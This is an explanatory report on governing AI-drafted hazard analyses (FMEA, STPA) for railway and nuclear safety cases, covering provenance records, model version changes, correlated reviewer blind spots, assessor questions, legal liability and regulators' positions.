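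The analysis found hazards that an accuracy test would miss. The tool might fail to log a call to the model. The model version or its instructions might change between runs without anyone knowing. Someone might email a report that still has unresolved errors, or tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. The researchers derived eight governance rules from these hazards and linked each rule to the part of the software that enforces it.

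For every analysis, the tool writes a run manifest. This file records the tool's version, the model's name, the full command, and two settings that affect repeatability: the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses, and the seed, which fixes the starting point for random choices. The manifest also contains hashes of the system description and of the instructions to the model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it no longer matches if anyone changes even one character.

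The tool logs each call to the model, recording the time, the step, the model and its settings, the lengths and hashes of the prompt and response, and any error. To avoid storing sensitive data, it keeps the full texts only if the user turns that on.

Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards, overconfident claims and missing links between hazards and constraints. If any check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless the engineer gives a written reason, which goes into the manifest. The engineer can always read the working files to repair them. The checks mostly concern form, so a draft that omitted the shared pipe could pass all eight.

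When DeepSeek-V3 returned eight cut-off responses, the tool recorded those entries as "not applicable". Tetteh and colleagues present this as a safeguard, because the log shows what happened. But "not analysed" would be a better label, because someone who reads only the table could take "not applicable" to mean that the command is safe.

### What the meta-STPA study found

The researchers ran the tool on automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, using models from five vendors. Even with the same instructions and settings, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4.

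The design of the tool explains much of this gap. Once the model has proposed a control structure, the software creates four entries for every control action, one for each way a control action can be unsafe in STPA, so the model can't skip any of them. However, the software creates no entries for control actions the model didn't list. The 45 entries correspond to about 11 control actions and the 183 to about 46, so the models evidently differed in how finely they divided the system or in how much of it they listed.

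The counts are also a poor measure of quality. They appear to include entries marked not applicable, since the tool writes one constraint for each applicable entry and GPT-4o's 45 entries led to only 35 constraints. No safety engineer judged whether the entries were right, so the 183 entries could be a more complete analysis or a more repetitive one.

The results are stable within each vendor, although the paper's abstract describes them as stable across five vendors. The team repeated the runs with two more seeds for every vendor except OpenAI. The standard deviation of the number of entries was at most 12% of the mean in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, and 24% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number each time.

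Tetteh and colleagues also report a result that they could not replicate. In an early run without fixed settings, the tool seemed to raise more of the eight governance rules when it analysed itself under stronger instructions, and it raised all eight only under the fullest instructions. In the same kind of test with the seed fixed and the temperature at zero, it raised six with no instructions and three with the fullest. After two more repeats, the researchers attributed most of the variation to noise. A company that had qualified the tool on the early run would have credited the instructions with an improvement that was probably due to chance.

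A stronger pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, raised all eight rules, which Tetteh and colleagues take as evidence that the rules follow from the tool's design. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models' instructions already contained the rules. Two weaker models raised six of the rules in a run without instructions, which supports the claim better.

Keeping records didn't improve the drafts. The team tested the tool on 20 requests written to provoke faults such as invented citations. Adding 21 instructions on how to do the analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. When the tool already had those instructions and a general set of AI principles, adding the eight governance rules made no significant difference. This is expected, because the records are meant to let people find out later where an error came from and what else it affected.

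### A provenance entry for one row

The manifest and log describe a whole run. A reviewer also needs a provenance record for each row, because rows of the same FMEA can come from different sources and receive different amounts of checking. This invented entry is for the row on the blocked sensing pipe.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Row | FMEA row 4, revision 2 |
| AI text | "Sensing pipe to switch A is blocked; B still stops the compressor"; full text in the project archive, hash 7c1e…04 |
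| Inputs to the AI tool | Piping drawing issue B, hash a93f…d2; parts list issue 4 |
| Model and settings | Vendor's dated version of 14 August 2026; temperature 0; seed 42 |
| Instructions | FMEA prompt, version 6, hash 51bb…9e |
| Run | Run 31, 2 September 2026; no errors logged |
| Automatic checks | Passed |
| Order of work | Reviewer wrote a hazard list on 1 September, before opening the draft |
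| Reviewer's sources | Piping drawing issue C; test procedure issue 2 |
| Decision | Merge with the row for switch B's pipe |
| Current author of each cell | AI: failure and cause. Reviewer: effect, detection, severity and likelihood |
| Items that depend on the row | Fault tree branch for loss of the trip; hazard log entry on overpressure |
| Signed | Reviewer's name, 4 September 2026, 25 minutes |

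In the earlier review, nobody could tell which issue of the piping drawing the AI tool had used. Here the third line shows that it was issue B, so the reviewer knows that every row involving the pipe is suspect. The line on passed checks is a reminder that those checks cover little, since the row was wrong when it passed.

Recording the author of each cell prevents a common ambiguity. "Drafted by AI, reviewed by an engineer" on a document's cover would be true even if the engineer had never looked at the likelihood column.

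For RAMS work, the full text matters more than the hash. A hash can prove that an archived prompt is unchanged, but nobody can recover a lost prompt from it. The unit may run for 30 years, and the vendor may withdraw the model much sooner, so the project can't rely on regenerating the draft. The project can keep the texts in its own controlled archive, which also deals with the concern about sensitive data, and put the hashes in the log. The software should fill in every field down to the automatic checks. If reviewers have to type those fields for 60 rows, they will soon copy them from one row to the next.

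### When the vendor changes the model

Adelard distinguishes AI systems that keep learning during use from those that finish training before deployment. It considers assurance of the first kind infeasible in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible change is safe. A hosted model with a fixed version belongs to the second kind. Using a general model name that the vendor always points to its newest model is closer to the first. The project should therefore specify a dated version in every call and have the vendor agree to a notice period before withdrawing that version.

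Even a fixed model name doesn't guarantee that the tool stays the same. Tetteh and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to vendors and may switch the computers behind a name without notice. The manifest would not reliably reveal such a switch, although they argue that it makes these changes detectable, because it records the name the user requested, which would stay the same. Only the responses would differ, and they can also differ by chance.

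To tell a real change from chance, the project needs a baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 207 entries for the infusion pump over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the range that should contain the next run 95% of the time is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation, $n$ the number of runs and $t_{n-1}$ the 97.5% point of Student's distribution. With three runs, the range is 150 to 264, so the model could lose a quarter of its output without raising an alarm. Ten runs with the same average and spread would narrow the range to 180 to 234.

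A count can also stay the same while the content changes, so someone has to compare the rows. Software can do a first match. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues removes common words from two entries $a$ and $b$, leaving the sets of words $T(a)$ and $T(b)$, and accepts a match if

$$\frac{|T(a)\cap T(b)|}{|T(a)\cup T(b)|} > 0.4.$$

"Ice blocks sensing pipe" and "frozen pressure line" describe the same failure but score 0 because they have no words in common. Opposites can score higher, as "outlet valve open" and "outlet valve closed" score 0.5 for sharing two of their four distinct words. In the study, comparing meanings with a second AI model raised the share of entries matched by 43 to 61 percentage points. Such a model could also confuse "open" with "closed", so an engineer should check the matches for the most dangerous failures.

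For these comparisons, the project needs a reference set of perhaps ten finished analyses that have never been public, with failures that engineers have confirmed. The re-checks depend on what has changed.

| Change | Re-checks before further use |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new version | Run the reference set several times on both versions; repeat the seeded-error test with reviewers; renew the tool classification |
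| The vendor withdraws the old version | The same, and mark which model wrote each row of any unfinished draft |
| Outputs drift under an unchanged name | Stop drafting; ask the vendor what changed; run the reference set; re-check rows drafted since the last normal result |
| The project changes the prompt, the settings or the source folder | Run the reference set for the types of analysis affected |
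| Someone discovers a systematic fault in a model | Search the provenance records for every row that model wrote, and re-check those the fault could affect |

A new model version doesn't by itself invalidate signed rows. If the reviewer checked a row against the drawing and the test procedure, those documents support it, whichever version drafted it. Rows that the reviewer accepted without opening a source are supported only by the old version's output, and the provenance record should identify them.

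## Independent assessment, responsibility and the regulators

A provenance record also helps people outside the project. *The Competence Shadow* points out that two FMEA tables can look identical when engineers reasoned through one and merely accepted the other from an AI tool. An independent safety assessor who receives only the tables can't tell which is which.

### Independence on the railway

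EN 50126 gives the designer, verifier, validator and assessor separate roles. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, bases the required degree of separation on the safety integrity level (SIL). From SIL 1 upwards, designers may not verify or validate their own work, and the rules get stricter at SIL 3 and SIL 4. An assessor can work for the same company as the designers if the project's managers have no authority over the assessor.

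EU Regulation 402/2013 adds a legal check for significant changes to the railway. The proposer, the organisation that wants to make the change, judges whether it is significant. The criteria include how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could be monitored or reversed. For a significant change, the proposer identifies the hazards and shows that it controls them. An assessment body then examines the process and its results. This body can be a person or an organisation, inside or outside the proposer's company, but it must be competent and independent.

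The assessment body's report doesn't bind the proposer, who may disagree with parts of it but has to justify this in writing. The proposer then signs a declaration that it controls all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level. Because the declaration covers only identified hazards, it is still true as worded if the AI draft, the reviewer and the assessment body all overlook the blocked sensing pipe in the air supply unit.

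### Independence in nuclear plant

A nuclear operator must have its safety assessment verified by qualified and experienced people who did not carry it out, before using it or submitting it to the regulator. This is the International Atomic Energy Agency's Requirement 21, quoted in *Experience in independent verification of safety analyses* (2015), on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire.

In the UK, a nuclear operator's own independent assessors review its safety cases, and a nuclear safety committee advises on the most important ones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, then examines a sample. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), its draft of new guidance for inspectors, ONR expects more independent review and challenge where the risk is higher.

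The railway and nuclear rules both define independence by who does the work and whom that person answers to. This protects a verifier from a manager who wants a quick signature, and it brings in someone who didn't make the original mistake. But it doesn't ensure that two people think differently if both consult the same AI model, and none of these rules requires them to use different models.

### When the checks share a model

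Suppose an AI-assisted safety case contains 200 errors, and the verifier and the assessor each miss 10% of errors. The verifier misses 20. If the assessor's misses are independent of the verifier's, the assessor catches 18 of those 20 and two get through, or 1% of the 200. If both rely on the same model and miss the same errors, all 20 get through, or 10%.

Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share $p$ of the errors and the correlation between their misses is $\phi$, the share that both miss is

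$$p^2+\phi\,p(1-p).$$

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | about 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | about 16 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 |

When two checks each miss 10% of errors, a correlation of just 0.11 between their misses doubles the number of errors that get past both. Adding a third check with the same miss rate cuts the share of errors that get through to 0.1% if all three are independent, but leaves it at 10% if all three share the same blind spots. In Siddique's model too, hiring more engineers doesn't reduce the loss from shared blind spots.

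Nobody has measured how strongly errors are correlated among RAMS reviewers who use the same model. Some correlation would exist even without AI, because engineers who trained on the same standards overlook some of the same things. Switching to another vendor's model is only of limited help, because models from different vendors often give the same wrong answer.

The risk depends on what each person uses the model for. The risk is small if the author drafts with a model and the assessor uses the same one to tidy the wording of a report. But if the verifier asks the model that wrote the draft whether anything was left out, the model will probably miss the same things again.

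Shared documents can cause the same problem. For the air supply unit, suppose the author and the verifier use models from different vendors, but both tools retrieve an outdatededition of the piping drawing, issue B, from the project folder. Both tools then describe two separate sensing pipes. Their agreement looks like confirmation, but it comes from using the same outdated drawing.

A better second check measures something different from the first. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposal for sorting nuclear waste in which an AI system uses a camera to pick out certain items, and a gamma detector that doesn't use AI then measures their radioactivity. Poor lighting might cause the AI system to make mistakes, but it wouldn't affect the detector. As described, though, the detector checks only the items the AI system has picked out, so it catches false identifications but not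 missed items.

For the overpressure trip, the equivalent is a test at full reservoir pressure, which doesn't depend on any model's output or any engineer's opinion about the pipe.

Regulators could share the blind spots too. The Idaho trial used an OpenAI model to draft its chapter, and the US regulator's own chatbot also runs on an OpenAI model. ONR mentions trials of language models to help with its regulatory work. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), plans to explore using AI to check that trains and infrastructure work safely together, according to its *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI*.

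For hazards that could kill someone, a sensible minimum is that either the verifier or the assessor searches the drawings before seeing any AI result. Each should also record which model and documents they used.

### What an assessor should ask

Siddique suggests three questions for assessors. The first is which order of work each analysis followed. The order can differ within one project. For example, the AI may have gone first on the FMEA and last on the fault tree. Assessors can establish the order from dated records, such as a hazard list that the reviewer saved before opening the AI's draft.

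The second question is whether the AI was good enough to do the first pass. Siddique wants the project to show that the AI finds a large enough share of the issues, or to justify AI-first work explicitly if the project can't show this. His published threshold is too low and rests on assumed values, so an assessor shouldn't use it as a pass mark. Blind repetitions and tests with deleted hazards are better evidence, provided they used the same type of analysis and the same model version as the project.

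The third question is where the safety claims came from. Siddique argues that if most failure modes came from the AI and people only edited the wording, the quality of the analysis depends on the AI's ability, not the engineers'. To check this, the assessor needs to know whether the AI or a person wrote each cell and what kind of changes the reviewers made.

These questions don't cover shared models, review time or whether anyone understands the result. The table adds questions on those points.

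| Question | Evidence | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Which order of work did each analysis follow? | Dated hazard lists and tool logs | One general statement for the whole project |
| Where the AI went first, how well does it do this task? | Blind repetitions and deleted-hazard tests | A vendor's accuracy figure for a different task |
| Who or what wrote each failure mode and claim? | Authorship of each cell; change log | Reviewers changed only the wording |
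| Which people used the same model or source folder? | Model version and document list for each role | Two tools read the same outdated drawing |
| Did the reviewers have enough time? | Time log and measured minutes per row | A manager cut the search for omissions |
| Can the person who signed explain the claim without the tool? | Interview over the drawings | The answers repeat the draft's phrases |
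| Which warnings did someone override? | Written reasons in the run record | Overrides with no reason, or no record of them |

The interview may be the most useful of these and takes perhaps half an hour. An assessor could ask the engineer who signed the air supply unit's fault tree why one cause can't disable both pressure switches. An engineer who has traced the connections will mention the pipe the switches share, while one who relied on the draft will probably answer that the switches are redundant. The interview also tests the understanding of hazards that ONR expects operators to demonstrate.

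Assessors can also suffer from automation bias, so they should write their own short list of hazards before they read the safety case. They should tell the client about any AI they use. Asking all seven questions about every document would be excessive, so the first three could apply to all AI-assisted analyses and the other four only to those where a missed hazard could kill someone.

### Who answers for an error

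No court seems to have ruled on an AI-drafted hazard analysis, so a court would probably rely on older law. Suppose nobody catches the missing pipe, the safety valve sticks, and an air reservoir bursts and injures a technician.

The duty holder, the organisation that runs the plant or railway, has primary responsibility for safety. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their staff and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. If prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Pointing to an AI draft wouldn't be enough, because a search for shared causes of failure takes a few hours and would therefore be reasonably practicable. Under EU law, railway operators and infrastructure managers are each responsible for their part of the system.

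Nuclear law is stricter. ONR states that the licensee can't delegate its prime responsibility for safety. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 also makes the licensee pay compensation for nuclear damage even if it was not at fault. A licensee may delegate some governance tasks to its suppliers, but ONR notes in the sandbox report that the licensee remains legally accountable.

The engineer who signs has personal duties too. The 1974 Act requires employees to take reasonable care for anyone their work affects. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers bars its members from signing documents unless they directed and controlled the preparation. Its Board of Ethical Review applied this rule to AI in Case 24-02, a hypothetical in which an engineer gives AI-generated design documents only a cursory review. The board found nothing wrong with using the tool, but judged that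 the engineer had failed to stay in charge of the work. It also found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, whereas ONR's draft principles are stricter on disclosure.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that didn't exist. It held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, including when they rely on someone else's AI-assisted work. A court could well take the same view of an engineer who signs a colleague's AI-drafted FMEA, though a false citation is much easier to detect than a missing hazard.

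An assessor's liability to the client depends mainly on the contract, while liability to other people depends on the kind of harm. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a ship sank after a classification society's surveyor had let it sail with temporary repairs. The House of Lords held that the society owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to an injured passenger. The injured technician's position is closer to the passenger's, although the assessor of a train component has less direct control over whether it enters service.

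The AI vendor will often be the hardest to hold responsible. Its contract usually limits what it owes the customer. Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but the technician would still have to show that the vendor owed a duty of care and that its negligence caused the burst. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. The technician could more easily claim against the maker of the defective air supply unit than against the vendor of a tool used to help write its FMEA.

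A duty holder that wants the vendor's help after an accident has to negotiate it beforehand. ONR warns that disputes over intellectual property can arise when a customer asks an AI supplier for evidence of performance, and recommends dealing with this early.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in September 2006, which did not involve AI, shows what happens when each party relies on the others. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written a safety case for it, QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, and a Ministry of Defence team had accepted the result.

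Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the safety case should have revealed the fire hazard but was full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave criticised all three organisations and named individuals in each.

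ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, has an appendix on the failings of the Nimrod safety case. An AI draft could make the same failings harder to see, because a language model can fill every field of a hazard log with plausible text. Anyone who opened the Nimrod log could see that some entries were unfinished.

### What the regulators have said

ONR's draft principles contain the most direct statement on AI-drafted safety cases. The owner of the safety case should oversee AI-generated material closely enough to be sure it suits its purpose. ONR also expects the safety case to make clear to the reader where AI has had "substantial influence over content or analysis".

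The draft doesn't define "substantial". An AI-drafted FMEA clearly qualifies, and an AI-formatted table of acronyms doesn't. Screening is harder to classify because an AI tool that flags faults may add no text and still determine which parts of the safety case reviewers examine closely, so it is safer to disclose it.

The principles guide inspectors and are mostly not law. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026), so the wording on AI could still change.

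ONR (2025) listed "artificial intelligence (AI)-enhanced drafting" as a phase of its review. ONR was referring to the drafting of its own principles, not approving operators' use of AI to draft safety cases. In the consultation document, ONR (2026) confirms that it used AI to draft the principles, with human oversight.

The sandbox report of April 2026 supports AI more openly but has less bearing on drafting. ONR states that the report isn't a formal regulatory position, and a separate regulatory team will make any decisions. Over seven months, regulators and nuclear companies discussed two uses of AI: inspecting X-ray images of welds and characterising waste. Both use models trained on labelled images for a single task.

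The weld inspection resembles the screening of documents. The AI sorts images into those with unacceptable defects and those it clears. A radiographer examines all the images in the first group but only a sample of those in the second. The target is to show with 95% confidence that the AI detects 90% of the defects that need action. By the same calculation as for seeded errors, an AI tested on 29 such defects would have to find all 29. No RAMS drafting tool described here has met a comparable test for hazards. Weld inspectors also have the advantage of being able to build up a collection of images with known defects.

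ONR found no fundamental reason such uses would be incompatible with existing UK regulation, though compatibility would depend on the detailed design of each. It also notes that a single-task image classifier is easier to check than a general-purpose generative model, so the report is weak evidence that ONR would accept an AI-drafted hazard analysis. Two of its findings still apply to AI drafting. Operators need enough expertise of their own to judge what an AI supplier sells them, and they need to consider how reliance on AI will affect staff skills where people still make the final decision.

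The UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. According to ONR's summary, the paper builds on existing engineering principles and covers human and organisational factors, system architecture, lifecycle management and the assurance case. It sorts uses of AI by their autonomy and by how much their failure would matter for safety. An FMEA drafting tool has low autonomy only if someone actually reviews its output.

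The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, applies the 1974 Act to AI as it does to any other technology. It expects employers to assess the risks of AI uses that affect health and safety and to control those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Regulations from 1999 also require an employer's risk assessments to be "suitable and sufficient". This test applies to the finished assessment, whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

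Rail regulators have published less on the subject. ORR promised to clarify its expectations on the safety risks of AI by the end of September 2026. The European Union Agency for Railways, which authorises trains that cross borders, appears to have no specific rule on AI-drafted safety analyses. Regulation 402/2013 as written therefore applies to them, and the assessment body has to decide how the use of AI affects the process it is assessing.

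None of these regulators has adopted the ban on generative AI in nuclear licensing that some critics want, and none has said how good a human review has to be. A project that measures its reviewers' catch rate therefore does more than any of them ask. In a strategy document, the Nuclear Institute, the UK's professional body for nuclear workers, calls for guidance on generative AI in safety case support and a joint working group with regulators.

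### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, reject or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

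A RAMS drafting tool is probably not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. AI is high-risk in two main cases. In the first, it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under certain EU product laws that require an outside body to assess it. In the second, it has one of a list of sensitive uses, which include safety components in the operation of road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A tool that writes the FMEA for a train's air supply unit isn't a component of the train and doesn't operate anything.

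An AI review tool would have to be a component of something to count as a safety component under the Act. The definition includes components whose malfunction endangers people, and a missing row in an FMEA could endanger people, but that danger alone does not make the tool a component. This would change if a nuclear operator connected the same model to the plant to decide when to close a valve.

Railways have a further exception. Most of the Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, don't apply directly to AI systems in products covered by the EU directive on rail interoperability. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes future rail rules. Even an AI system that controls a train's brakes would therefore meet Article 14's requirements through rail law.

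An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for products, instead of August 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

A project can still use Article 14 as a checklist when it buys a drafting tool. It could ask for a tool that shows the source of each row, marks what it couldn't find, and makes rejecting a row as easy as accepting it. A warning alone wouldn't meet the article's point on automation bias, so the project could also ask for a setting that hides the draft until the reviewer has saved a list of hazards.
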